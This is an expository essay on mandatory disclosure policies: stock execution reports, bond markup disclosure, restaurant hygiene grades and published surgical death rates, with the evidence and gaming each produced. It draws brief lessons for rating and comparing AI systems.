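The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the reporting rule, now called Rule 605, in November 2000. The SEC's *Execution Quality Statistics* explains to investors that each venue must report stock by stock, with separate figures for orders of various sizes. A companion rule requires brokers to disclose where they send orders and what venues pay them for those orders.

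A venue's average effective spread depends partly on the mix of orders it receives. Some buyers know something that the market doesn't, and the price tends to rise soon after they buy. Whoever sold to them loses money, so a venue that receives many such orders has to charge more. The reports therefore include a second figure, the realized spread, which compares the price paid with the midpoint five minutes after the trade. If the midpoint in the example has risen to $10.06 by then, the realized spread is 2 cents, and the other 2 cents roughly reflect how hard the order was to fill.

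The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Boehmer, Jennings and Wei (2006), in *Public Disclosure and Private Decisions*, found that the New York Stock Exchange had one of the highest effective spreads on orders to buy or sell immediately but generally one of the lowest realized spreads, apparently because it received harder orders. The adjustment is crude, because prices also move within five minutes for unrelated reasons. In Tower Research's *605 Reports*, one reporting firm still warns readers that the figures don't allow a complete comparison, since each venue's statistics reflect only the types of orders it receives.

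### Whether orders moved to better venues

Boehmer and two co-authors tested whether brokers sent more orders to venues with good figures. They needed a measure of cost from both before and after the rule, so they calculated spreads from public records of trades and quotes. They compared the year ending in May 2001, just before the rule took effect, with the year starting in December 2001.

In a sample of 1,016 stocks before the rule, a one-standard-deviation rise in a venue's spread was followed by a 3.9% fall in its share of trading the next month. After the rule, the fall was 18.2%. A venue with 10% of the market would have dropped to about 9.6% before the rule and 8.2% after it. In a smaller sample of 258 stocks that all traded on the same six venues, the fall was indistinguishable from zero before the rule and 8% after it. But this difference was no longer statistically significant after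 accounting for each venue's costs in other stocks.

The researchers next compared each month's orders with the reported figures from two months earlier, because January's report need not appear until the end of February. In the smaller sample, a venue whose reported spread was 5.4 cents higher later received about 4% fewer immediate orders, other things equal. Being 110 seconds slower reduced its orders by less than 1%. Most venues that paid brokers for orders also lost business after poor results, so the payments didn't entirely protect them.

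Boehmer and colleagues say they can't statistically separate the effect of the reports from that of software brokers were adopting around the same time. The software searches several markets for the best current price, so it would send orders to cheaper venues even if nobody read a report. When the researchers added a venue's spread in the current month to their calculation, the effect of the old report shrank by about a fifth but didn't disappear, which suggests that the software was not the whole explanation.

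Some evidence suggests that the venues changed too. The Boston Stock Exchange cited the reports when it altered its trading system. The largest dealer in Nasdaq stocks said that the reports, together with the move to decimal prices, had forced traditional dealers to automate. Differences in spreads between venues roughly halved from August 2001 to June 2004, mostly because spreads narrowed at the expensive venues. Still, venues with persistently high spreads stayed in business. Some may have handled difficult orders well, and others may have kept brokers loyal by paying them.

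### Falling spreads and decimal prices

Investors' costs fell after the rule, as they should have if publication worked. Another study found that quoted and effective spreads declined significantly for stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq.

Decimal pricing is the obvious rival explanation for the drop in spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices. Until 2001, most American share prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, so the spread could hardly be less than 6.25 cents. Exchanges finished switching to cents only a few months before the reports began, and spreads could then shrink to one cent even without disclosure. The study concluded that neither decimal prices, nor the long-run decline in spreads, nor changes in the stocks themselves accounted for the drop.

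The result is encouraging, but it depends on how well statistical adjustments can separate two large changes so close together. The same problem affects the before-and-after comparison of brokers' choices, because most of the "before" year preceded decimal prices and all of the "after" year followed them. Finer prices give venues more room to compete, so brokers may have had more reason to compare venues even without the reports.

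Although spreads narrowed, the number of shares offered at the best price fell for stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, which matters to anyone placing a large order. The study still concluded that the market was better overall.

### The Instinet and Inet fines

Rule 605 doesn't require an outside auditor to check the figures. In 2005 two electronic trading venues, Instinet and Inet, agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle the SEC's allegations of inaccurate reports. Boehmer and colleagues describe the settlement as the first sign that the SEC was policing the data. Other venues made errors without the same consequences. The Archipelago exchange measured its Nasdaq trades against the wrong benchmark for about six months in 2003, and the wholesaler Trimark had to replace its report for March 2004.

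Large brokers have some protection because they can compare a venue's report with their own records of the orders they sent there. Researchers can compare reports with the public trade data, but that is a weak check. Boehmer and colleagues ranked four venues or groups of venues by each source and found that a venue's two ranks matched exactly in 34% of cases and were within one place in 76%. Unrelated rankings would match 25% of the time and be within one place 62.5% of the time. Poor agreement doesn't prove that the reports were wrong, because the public data don't record when an order arrived and so measure something slightly different. But the comparison could easily have missed a venue that made its figures look slightly better than they were.

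### An experiment with real trades

Two decades later, for *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) opened accounts at six American brokers, mostly large ones, and traded with their own money. Between December 2021 and May 2023, they placed identical orders at different brokers, for randomly selected stocks at random times, and usually sold the shares within half an hour. The analysis uses about 150,000 of these trades. Because the orders were the same, a wholesaler couldn't look better by receiving easier ones.

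At each broker, some wholesalers consistently gave worse prices than others. The gap in trading costs ranged from 42% to 151% of the broker's average, and past costs predicted later ones well. Brokers could therefore have saved their customers money by choosing wholesalers on past performance, which cut trading costs by 34% on average in a simulation. Most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, and only one responded to past costs to a statistically significant degree. About two-thirds sent more of their orders to the wholesalers with higher costs.

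This is a serious problem for the theory that professional readers will act on the figures. These brokers had a legal duty to act. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, requires a broker to review the quality of its executions at least quarterly. If the broker finds material differences between venues, it must change its routing or justify not doing so.

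Ernst and colleagues found nearly the opposite using private records from three large brokers that together handle more than half of the American retail market. A wholesaler received 1.0% to 1.2% fewer orders for each percentage point by which its cost ratio was worse, and 6% to 9% fewer when it dropped one place in a broker's ranking.

The two studies may both be right, because they looked at different orders. Most of the experimental trades were for fewer than 100 shares, known as odd lots. One of the three brokers in the private data at first paid little attention to odd lots, and its routing of them resembled the sluggish pattern in the experiment. When it made odd lots a priority, wholesalers quickly cut their charges on them from over 80% of the quoted spread to under 30%. Charges on large orders rose at the same time, so the wholesalers apparently shifted their best prices to the orders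 the broker was paying attention to.

Wholesalers also seem to have timed their prices around the brokers' reviews. Two of the brokers adjusted their routing monthly, usually at the start of the month. Wholesalers far behind their nearest competitor gave worse prices, but much more so early in the month than just before the next review.

The three brokers relied on their own records to judge wholesalers, so their responsiveness is weak evidence about the public reports. Those reports arrive late and, before the recent amendments, left out odd lots, which make up about 60% of orders. The reports probably matter more to outsiders. For example, Global Trading's *SIG takes execution-quality lead as October price improvement jumps* uses them to rank wholesalers for industry readers. It put Susquehanna narrowly ahead in October 2025, but weighting trades by dollar value put Citadel Securities first.

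### What averages by venue hide

Until 2026 an outsider could see how well a wholesaler treated its customers on average, but not how well it treated each broker's customers. Suppose two wholesalers each fill the same number of orders from two brokers, at these invented shares of the quoted spread:

| | Broker A's customers | Broker B's customers | Wholesaler's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler V | 50% | 50% | 50% |
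| Wholesaler W | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Broker's average | 40% | 55% | |

The old reports contained only the last column, in which W looks better. Broker B's customers do worse at W, and they couldn't have learned from the reports that broker A would get them better prices.

The public reports and the experimental trades led to different findings about the arrival of a new wholesaler, Jane Street, in 2022. Earlier research based on the public reports had found no change in competitors' prices, according to Huang and colleagues, but in the experimental trades, competitors' costs at one broker fell by 14%.

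The SEC's *Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2024) amended the rule to fill part of this gap. Brokers with more than 100,000 customer accounts must now report the quality of the executions their customers receive, which their earlier routing reports did not cover comprehensively, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes. Every reporting firm must also publish a short summary, which must be free and in a standard format according to the SEC's *2025 Order Execution Summary (OES) Data Report* (2025). In the example, investors could now see the bottom row but not the four figures in the middle, because brokers don't have to break their results down by wholesaler.

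The SEC postponed compliance from December 2025 to August 1, 2026. In its *New Rule 605 Designated Participant Authorization Form* (2026), FINRA told firms to publish their first reports, covering August, before the end of September. It is unclear whether the brokers met that deadline. FINRA's undated list, *NMS Stock Order Execution Information (SEC Rule 605 Reports)*, shows only one firm under "Broker-Dealer", but brokers may register with a stock exchange instead. In an October blog post, *Where Your Stock Order Actually Goes*, Holloran says the reports were due but quotes no figures from them. It is too early to know whether the reports have changed anything.

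### Bond markups and Europe's abandoned reports

Amateur investors can benefit from disclosure when the figure concerns their own purchase. American bond dealers and advisers earn a markup, the difference between what one customer receives for a bond and what the next one pays. If one investor sells a bond for $100 and another buys it for $102.50, the markup is $2.50. For years the buyer's confirmation showed only the $102.50. A diligent buyer could look up recent trades in a public database and work out the markup, but some buyers didn't know they were paying one.

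Since May 2018 bond dealers have had to state their markup on the confirmation, but only for retail customers and only if the dealer makes the offsetting trade on the same day. Cuny, Even-Tov and Watts (2021), in *From Implicit to Explicit*, used these limits as a natural experiment. They measured how the gap between same-day and other markups changed for small trades, then subtracted the corresponding change for large trades, which the rule didn't cover. This removes any general shift in bond costs, and any shift that affected all same-day trades or all small ones.

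Markups on the trades covered by the rule fell by 4.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 5%, which saves $4.40 on a $10,000 trade. They fell more on the smallest trades and on bonds that rarely change hands, where customers would have had the most trouble working out the markup themselves. The effect is modest, but the evidence that disclosure caused it is stronger than for the stock reports. Dealers changed their conduct even though the information was already public, apparently because customers no longer had to look for it.

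The European Union had the opposite experience. From 2018 it required trading venues to publish detailed quarterly reports on execution quality (RTS 27) and brokers to publish yearly reports on their five main venues (RTS 28). In 2021 the EU suspended the venue reports. Its stated reasons were that people rarely read them, as the low number of downloads showed, and that they didn't allow meaningful comparisons. In 2024 it abolished both requirements. European brokers also had a duty to seek the best result for their customers, so such a duty evidently doesn't guarantee that professionals will read the reports venues must publish.

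### What AI would need for a similar effect

The nearest equivalent to a broker is a deployer that buys access to models from several developers and chooses among them for its users. A bank or hospital system with technical staff could check a developer's published error rate against its own records, as large brokers can with venues. Few people who use a chatbot at home could do this. They might benefit more from something like the bond confirmation, such as a notice that the assistant is often wrong about the kind of question they just asked.

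A legislature could also require deployers to compare systems every quarter and either switch or explain why not, a duty modeled on the brokers'. Somebody would have to enforce it, as FINRA does for brokers. In July 2026 the online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay FINRA $850,000 over claims that it had failed to review its customers' executions properly, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. The duty would also have to protect the people the system affects. Unlike a broker's customers, who can leave if they get poor prices, a rejected loan applicant has little influence over the bank that chose the software.

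Switching is harder for deployers than for brokers, who can redirect orders without breaking a contract. A deployer may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its staff. In Huang and colleagues' model of expensive switching, the wholesaler with the most business raises its charges because it earns more from the customers who stay than it loses from those who leave. A dominant AI developer could similarly let quality slip without losing many clients. Deployers could reduce this risk by using two developers' models and sending each a random share of similar requests, which would also let them compare the models fairly.

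The published figures would also need to cover individual deployers. A developer's average can hide much worse results for one deployer's customers, such as an airline's, just as a wholesaler's average can hide much worse results for one broker's customers.

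## Restaurant hygiene grades and customers

Restaurant customers know much less than stockbrokers. They can't see the kitchen and seldom learn which meal made them ill. Hygiene grades suit them because each is a single letter, posted where people decide whether to go in. For years the grades were the standard example of disclosure that works. *Full Disclosure* treats them as a model for other policies, relying on a study of Los Angeles. That study's most striking result, a large drop in illness, has not held up well when other researchers have reexamined it.

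### From the kitchen to the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted to require grade cards, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. The county already inspected restaurants about twice a year at random times, but customers had rarely seen the results.

An inspection starts at 100 points, and the inspector subtracts a set number for each violation. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) lists some of the deductions at the time: 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 5 for badly washed utensils, 3 for signs of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. A kitchen with all four would score 85. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while a restaurant below 70 has to post its numerical score. Under the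 1998 rules, the county closed a restaurant after two scores in a row below 60, or at once for a severe problem such as an infestation.

Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make display compulsory. In the first quarter of 1998, fewer than 5% of restaurants were in places that required it, and by the end of the year 80% were. Elsewhere, inspectors issued the same grade card, but owners could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found no sign that when a city made display compulsory depended on how clean or prosperous its restaurants were, so they could compare restaurants under compulsory and optional display.

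### Scores, revenue and hospital admissions

The study used inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and hospital admissions throughout California from 1995 to 1999. These are its estimates of what the cards changed:

| | Display compulsory | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of a restaurant with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
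| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness | −20% | −13% |

The evidence on revenue is the most convincing. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its score. Once display was compulsory, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B, or roughly $13,000 a year for a restaurant with average revenue. Because the county inspected at random times, the researchers could compare restaurants that already had a card with others still waiting for one.

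Where display was optional, a poor grade did a restaurant little harm. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet. News coverage had stressed that the cards were compulsory, without explaining that many cities hadn't adopted the rule.

The rise in scores is harder to interpret, because every restaurant in the county got a card at its next inspection, leaving no ungraded group for comparison. The county also changed its scoring rules in July 1997 and March 1998, which by the study's estimate raised scores by about 8 and 2 points respectively. The figures in the table exclude both effects. Scores had dipped after the television report, presumably because inspectors became stricter, so part of the later rise may have come from inspectors relaxing again.

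The study became famous for finding that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose slightly in Los Angeles, so people weren't just going to hospital less. Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner, because customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop.

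Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, have adopted restaurant grading since the study appeared. Officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the adoption debates that later researchers identified.

### The salmonella outbreak

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) describes how the reexamination grew out of plans for a separate study, a randomized trial of grading in the Seattle area with hospital admissions as a main outcome. The researchers found that admissions varied too much to detect even a 20% effect, and wondered why Los Angeles had been different.

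They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26, covering 1983 to 2009. They also collected the reports of foodborne illness that California requires doctors and laboratories to file. These reports covered 1990 to 2015, and those for salmonella went back to 1964. Illness reports are much more complete than hospital records. Los Angeles County averaged 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year in the late 1990s, but only 213 hospital admissions for it.

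The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which affected Southern California and peaked around 1994. It apparently came mainly from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases fell for the rest of the decade. The original data started in 1995, after the peak, and the comparison area was California outside Los Angeles, much of which the outbreak had missed.

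Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants at all. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in the two counties:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then repeated the original calculation as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grade cards in 1998. The estimated effect of compulsory cards there was a drop in admissions of about 24%, although no county in the area had changed its grading policy. The same calculation gave a drop of about 27% for Los Angeles, slightly more than in the original study because of small differences in the data.

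The original statistical model also wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Foodborne admissions there were falling, while other digestive admissions were rising. Correcting this but keeping the rest of California as the comparison leaves a drop of about 18%. The effect disappears when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. Foodborne admissions fell by about 17% in both areas, and other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9%.

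The outbreak may also explain why Jin and Leslie estimated in the original study that meals at home had become safer by about as much as restaurant meals. They suggested that supermarkets, which also got grade cards, had cleaned up, but safer eggs would have had the same effect.

In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Jin and Leslie accept that the drop in Los Angeles is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but maintain that it is pronounced compared with central and Northern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may also have made restaurants in neighboring counties cleaner.

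Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find it implausible that grading in Los Angeles reduced illness across Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles, and gradually, since inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. But the apparent effect was equally large across the region from the first quarter of 1998. They also show that adding just two earlier years of data, 1993 and 1994, makes Northern California an unsuitable comparison, because admissions there were already following a different trend before grading began.

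The outbreak is the better explanation, but this doesn't prove that grading had no effect on health. The corrected estimate for compulsory cards is zero, with a margin of error from roughly an 18% fall to a 22% rise. These data could not detect a benefit of 5% or 10%, which would be well worth having.

Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a favorable study, which cited the Los Angeles result before the reanalysis appeared. Food Safety Magazine's *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* describes a survey in which agencies that graded inspections reported 61% fewer outbreaks than agencies that didn't. Grading alone probably doesn't explain a difference that large, and agencies that choose to grade may be better funded or more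 diligent in other ways.

Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the original findings on revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand. Customers evidently responded to the grade cards. Whether we can conclude that kitchens became cleaner depends largely on how reliable the inspection scores are.

### Why so many restaurants score exactly 90

Before Los Angeles introduced grade cards, the distribution of restaurant inspection scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a tall spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a smaller one at 80. Because the card in the window shows only a letter, moving from 89 to 90 is worth thousands of dollars a year to a restaurant, while moving from 90 to 100 is worth nothing. Some U.S. airlines respond to a similar threshold by concentrating on flights that are about to count as late.

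A spike can occur because restaurants do just enough cleaning to get an A, or because inspectors overlook a violation when a kitchen is a point or two short. Jin and Leslie thought the second explanation much more plausible. To test whether kitchens had improved anyway, they looked at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. An inspector can't easily ignore these, because a colleague may notice them on the next visit. Such violations fell by about 19%, which is probably the best remaining evidence that the cards made restaurants cleaner.

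Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, found a more direct test of leniency. In Los Angeles, most violations carry a fixed deduction, but for eleven of them the inspector deducts 2 or 4 points depending on severity. Suppose that two kitchens each commit one of these eleven violations:

| | Kitchen X | Kitchen Y |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost for other violations | 8 | 5 |
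| Score if the inspector deducts 2 | 90 (A) | 93 (A) |
| Score if the inspector deducts 4 | 88 (B) | 91 (A) |

Kitchen Y is cleaner, so its violation should be the milder one at least as often as X's. But in 140,163 inspections from 2014 to 2016, restaurants in X's position were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction. Makofske estimates that inspectors adjusted the score to improve the grade in up to 5,921 cases. That is 4% of all inspections and 27% of those in which the choice between 2 and 4 points decided the letter.

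Several details suggest that restaurants weren't simply aiming for 90. The pattern held for all eleven violations, including poor handwashing, which takes almost no effort to avoid while an inspector is watching. It also appeared at the boundary between B and C, where few restaurants would aim to score. About two-thirds of the restaurants that got an A in this way did so only once in two years, although a restaurant that knew how to score 90 should have been able to do it again. The suspicious scores also clustered in certain parts of the county, as one would expect if some inspectors were more lenient than others.

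This test can't detect violations that an inspector saw but left out of the report. A rule change in Las Vegas made it possible to detect them. Inspectors there add up penalty points, called demerits, and a restaurant with 10 or fewer gets an A. Until 2013, each minor violation added one demerit. After that, inspectors still recorded minor violations, but these no longer added demerits or affected the grade.

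Makofske (2022), in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, compared inspections before and after the change. Under the old rule, inspectors appear to have left out 38% or 39% of minor violations when a restaurant already had 8 to 10 demerits for more serious ones. They appear to have left out about 90% when it had exactly 10 and a single minor violation would have meant a B. Las Vegas also charged restaurants $118 for a B and $477 for a C, so inspectors may have wanted to spare them the fine as well as the publicity.

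Los Angeles tried to fix the problem in 2017 by deducting 3 more points from any restaurant with more than one 4-point violation. A kitchen with two such violations and no others used to score 92 and would now score 89, a B. If the inspector records one of the two as a 2-point violation, the kitchen scores 94 and keeps its A. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment* (Makofske, 2025) reports that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new penalty put the grade at risk.

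The inspectors whose leniency increased most near the grade boundary seem to have been stricter in general. Many of their colleagues readily chose the smaller deduction whether or not it affected the grade. If the county had disciplined every inspector whose scores bunched at 90, it might have been left with those who reported least.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found problems with grading well beyond Los Angeles. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so grades gave customers little basis for comparison. In New York, inspectors scored so differently from one another that grades were an unreliable measure of kitchen hygiene. Grading also diverted inspectors' time to disputes over grades. Food Safety News reports a 35% rise in New York restaurants with an A, but this is therefore weak evidence that kitchens became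 cleaner.

### Display by choice, by law and online

In Los Angeles, restaurants' hygiene scores rose almost as much where displaying grades was optional as where it was compulsory. It is still unclear whether display needs to be compulsory, because owners in the optional areas may have been preparing for a compulsory rule that most of them would soon face.

Inspectors in England and Wales rate food businesses from 0 to 5. Wales has required businesses to display the rating since 2013, while display in England is voluntary. Display is much more common in Wales, and in England the businesses with low ratings are the least likely to show them, so the Welsh rule mainly informs customers about the places they would most want to avoid. It is less clear whether the rule made Welsh kitchens cleaner, because ratings have risen in both countries and inspectors may be lenient when they know a low rating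 will hurt a business.

Maricopa County in Arizona went further than England and made the grade itself optional. Since 2011, inspectors have asked managers whether they want a letter grade. Many managers declined, and the cleaner restaurants weren't consistently the ones that accepted, so unraveling failed here too.

Putting scores where people already look may matter as much as requiring disclosure. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Measures of users' intent to buy fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. They fell by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent warning for the worst restaurants. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, which could mean that their kitchens became cleaner or that inspectors became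 more lenient.

Louisville had posted grade cards since 1996 and published scores on the city's website since 2009. Makofske found that hygiene scores at independent restaurants still improved significantly after Yelp began showing the scores in 2013.

### A letter grade for an AI system

A legislature could require every chatbot to display a grade of A, B or C on its opening screen. Restaurant revenue figures from Los Angeles suggest that some users would act on the grade. There is no similar evidence that users act on the spreadsheets that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act.

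Users of AI systems disagree about what they want much more than diners do, since nearly every diner wants a clean kitchen. Leslie himself warned that restaurant-style grades would not work well for health insurers, because some customers want low prices and others want the best care at any price (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Similarly, a chatbot could get a B either for answering too many dangerous questions or for refusing too many harmless ones, and a nurse, or a parent choosing for a child, would want to know which.

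The cut-off would also distort developers' incentives. A developer with a score of 88 would have a strong reason to gain two more points, by improving the system or by arguing with the grader. One with 91 would have little reason to improve, and one with 62 might decide that an A was out of reach. Los Angeles inspectors are public employees with no direct stake in a restaurant's revenue, yet many still gave an A to restaurants that fell just short of it. An auditor paid by the developer would be under more pressure to do the same.

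Makofske suggests posting the score next to the letter, as Georgia does. A point near a grade boundary then matters less, although many people will still look only at the letter. Regulators should also publish the individual findings behind each grade. Outsiders could detect the leniency in Los Angeles and Las Vegas because both health departments release data on the violations their inspectors record.

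AI regulators could send each sampled conversation to a different grader, who would not know which company it came from or how close that company was to a B. Health departments lack this option because a restaurant inspector inevitably knows roughly how many points a kitchen has already lost.

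## Hospital outcome reports and the choice of patients

Published surgical death rates are a closer parallel to statistics on AI systems than restaurant hygiene grades are, because heart surgeons can lower their death rates by turning away the sickest patients, and AI systems can likewise refuse requests. Restaurants can't raise their grades by turning away diners. Researchers have studied published surgical death rates since the early 1990s, and the early studies are much more favorable than the better-designed ones that followed.

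The best-known reports cover coronary artery bypass surgery, which uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues note in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that no other state at the time required public reports that used more clinical detail than ordinary hospital discharge records contain.

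Both states adjusted for how ill patients were by comparing observed deaths with expected deaths. The adjustment can't remove the effect of chance, which matters a great deal for a single surgeon's death rate. New York's report on 1994 named surgeons who had performed more than 200 bypass operations in three years, according to *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (Cost Management for Cardiac Care, 1997). A surgeon with six deaths in 200 operations has a death rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. One more death would raise the rate by half a percentage point.

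### New York's death rate falls

In 1994 Edward Hannan, who had helped develop New York's reporting system, and several colleagues published the result that made it famous. Risk-adjusted mortality after bypass surgery had fallen by 41% in three years:

| | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.52% | 2.78% |
| Deaths expected from patients' recorded illnesses | 2.62% | 3.54% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% |

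The last row is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by the state's average death rate for the whole period, about 3.1%. The raw death rate fell by only 21%. The rest of the improvement in the last row comes from the middle row, because patients in 1992 appeared 35% more likely to die than patients in 1989. If they really were that much sicker, New York's hospitals deserved credit for more than the fall in the raw rate.

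Mortality also fell in places that did not publish outcomes. In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali and colleagues (1997) found a decline similar to New York's in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of outcomes. Mortality also fell in northern New England, where heart surgeons compared their results confidentially and visited one another's hospitals. Bypass surgery was getting safer in general, so comparing New York's mortality before and after the reports overstates their effect.

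A comparison with the rest of the country gives a smaller estimate. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that Eric Peterson and colleagues, using national Medicare data in 1998, found a 33% fall in deaths after bypass surgery among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationwide. In 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. The reports could account for the 14-point difference, though other things about New York's hospitals may also have been changing.

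New Jersey provides slightly better evidence because its program started later. Hannan's later study, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, compared regions from 1994 to 1999 and found lower mortality in those with public reports or formal improvement programs. Mortality trends were similar except in New Jersey, the only region to start a program during those years, where mortality fell significantly. However, the study groups public reports with improvement programs, so it can't show how much publication itself contributed.

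All of these studies count deaths only among people who had the operation. A hospital can improve such a figure without operating any better.

### Recording more illnesses

One way a hospital can improve its risk-adjusted death rate is to record more risk factors, which raises the number of expected deaths. In 1995 Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld examined the data that New York's hospitals had sent to the state. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. The patients themselves are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

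Some of the increase was probably legitimate. Hospitals had less reason to fill in the forms carefully before the state used them to judge surgeons, so the 1989 records may have left out many real illnesses. But even honest improvements in record-keeping create a false improvement in the risk-adjusted death rate. Suppose a hospital has 30 deaths in 1,000 operations every year. If better records raise its expected deaths from 25 to 35, its ratio of observed to expected deaths drops from 1.20 to 0.86, which moves it from worse than average to better than average.

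If all hospitals increase their recording of illnesses equally, a regulator can keep the rankings about right by recalculating the formula each year. Recalculation doesn't help when some hospitals record more aggressively than others. It also can't fix a comparison over time, such as the 41% decline, if the meaning of a recorded illness has changed.

### Turning patients away

The other way is to avoid patients who are likely to die. Risk adjustment is supposed to make this pointless, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the state's form records.

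Suppose that 100 patients need surgery. Ninety are routine cases with a 2% risk of death. The other ten are very ill, and the state's formula gives each a 10% risk. From their scans, the surgeon can tell that the true risk is 20%. Without surgery, 30% of these ten would die. On average, the results would be:

| | Surgeon accepts everyone | Surgeon refuses the ten sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 1.8 |
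| Actual deaths after surgery | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Deaths among refused patients | 0 | 3.0 |
| All deaths | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The surgeon who refuses the ten patients looks average instead of poor, but one more person dies, and the published figures don't include that death.

Dranove and colleagues point out that surgeons may prefer easy patients even if the formula is right on average. Mediocre and excellent surgeons have the most similar results on healthy patients, so a mediocre surgeon can hide the difference in skill by treating mostly healthy people. Very ill patients also make results more erratic. A surgeon may lose her reputation if bad luck puts her at the bottom of the table, while good luck brings a much smaller reward.

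In a survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them more selective about whom they operated on, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Surgeons who disliked the reports had a reason to exaggerate their harm, but it is less obvious why they would admit to turning patients away.

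### Counting everyone who had a heart attack

To find out whether avoidance hurt patients, Dranove and colleagues studied people who might have needed surgery, whether or not they had it. They used Medicare records on nearly 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. The reports could hardly affect who was in this group, because a heart attack is an emergency and nearly everyone who survives long enough goes to the nearest suitable hospital. The researchers compared changes in care and outcomes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in the other states, to remove the effect of any nationwide progress in surgery.

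Hospital spending in the previous year is a crude measure of how ill patients were, but it comes from insurance claims made before the surgery, so surgeons couldn't manipulate it. Between 1990 and 1994, the average prior-year spending of bypass patients fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania, from $4,850 to $4,511, and hardly changed elsewhere. For heart attack patients as a whole, it rose by 8% or 9% both in those two states and elsewhere. Surgeons in the two reporting states had evidently shifted toward healthier patients.

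This also makes the 35% rise in New York's expected deaths look doubtful. The rise suggests that bypass patients were becoming much sicker, and it helped the ratings of surgeons and hospitals, who could influence the measure. The other measure, which they could not influence, suggests that patients were becoming healthier, although the two cover somewhat different years and patients.

The researchers then estimated the effect of the reports on heart attack patients over the following year. "Sicker" patients are those who were in the hospital during the year before their heart attack, about 29% of all patients. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's reports began to have an effect. The figures for sicker patients combine the study's general estimate with its additional estimate for that group.

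| Estimated effect within a year | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 points | About zero |
| Had angioplasty | No clear change | −1.5 to −1.7 points |
| Hospital spending | About +3% | +5% to +6% |
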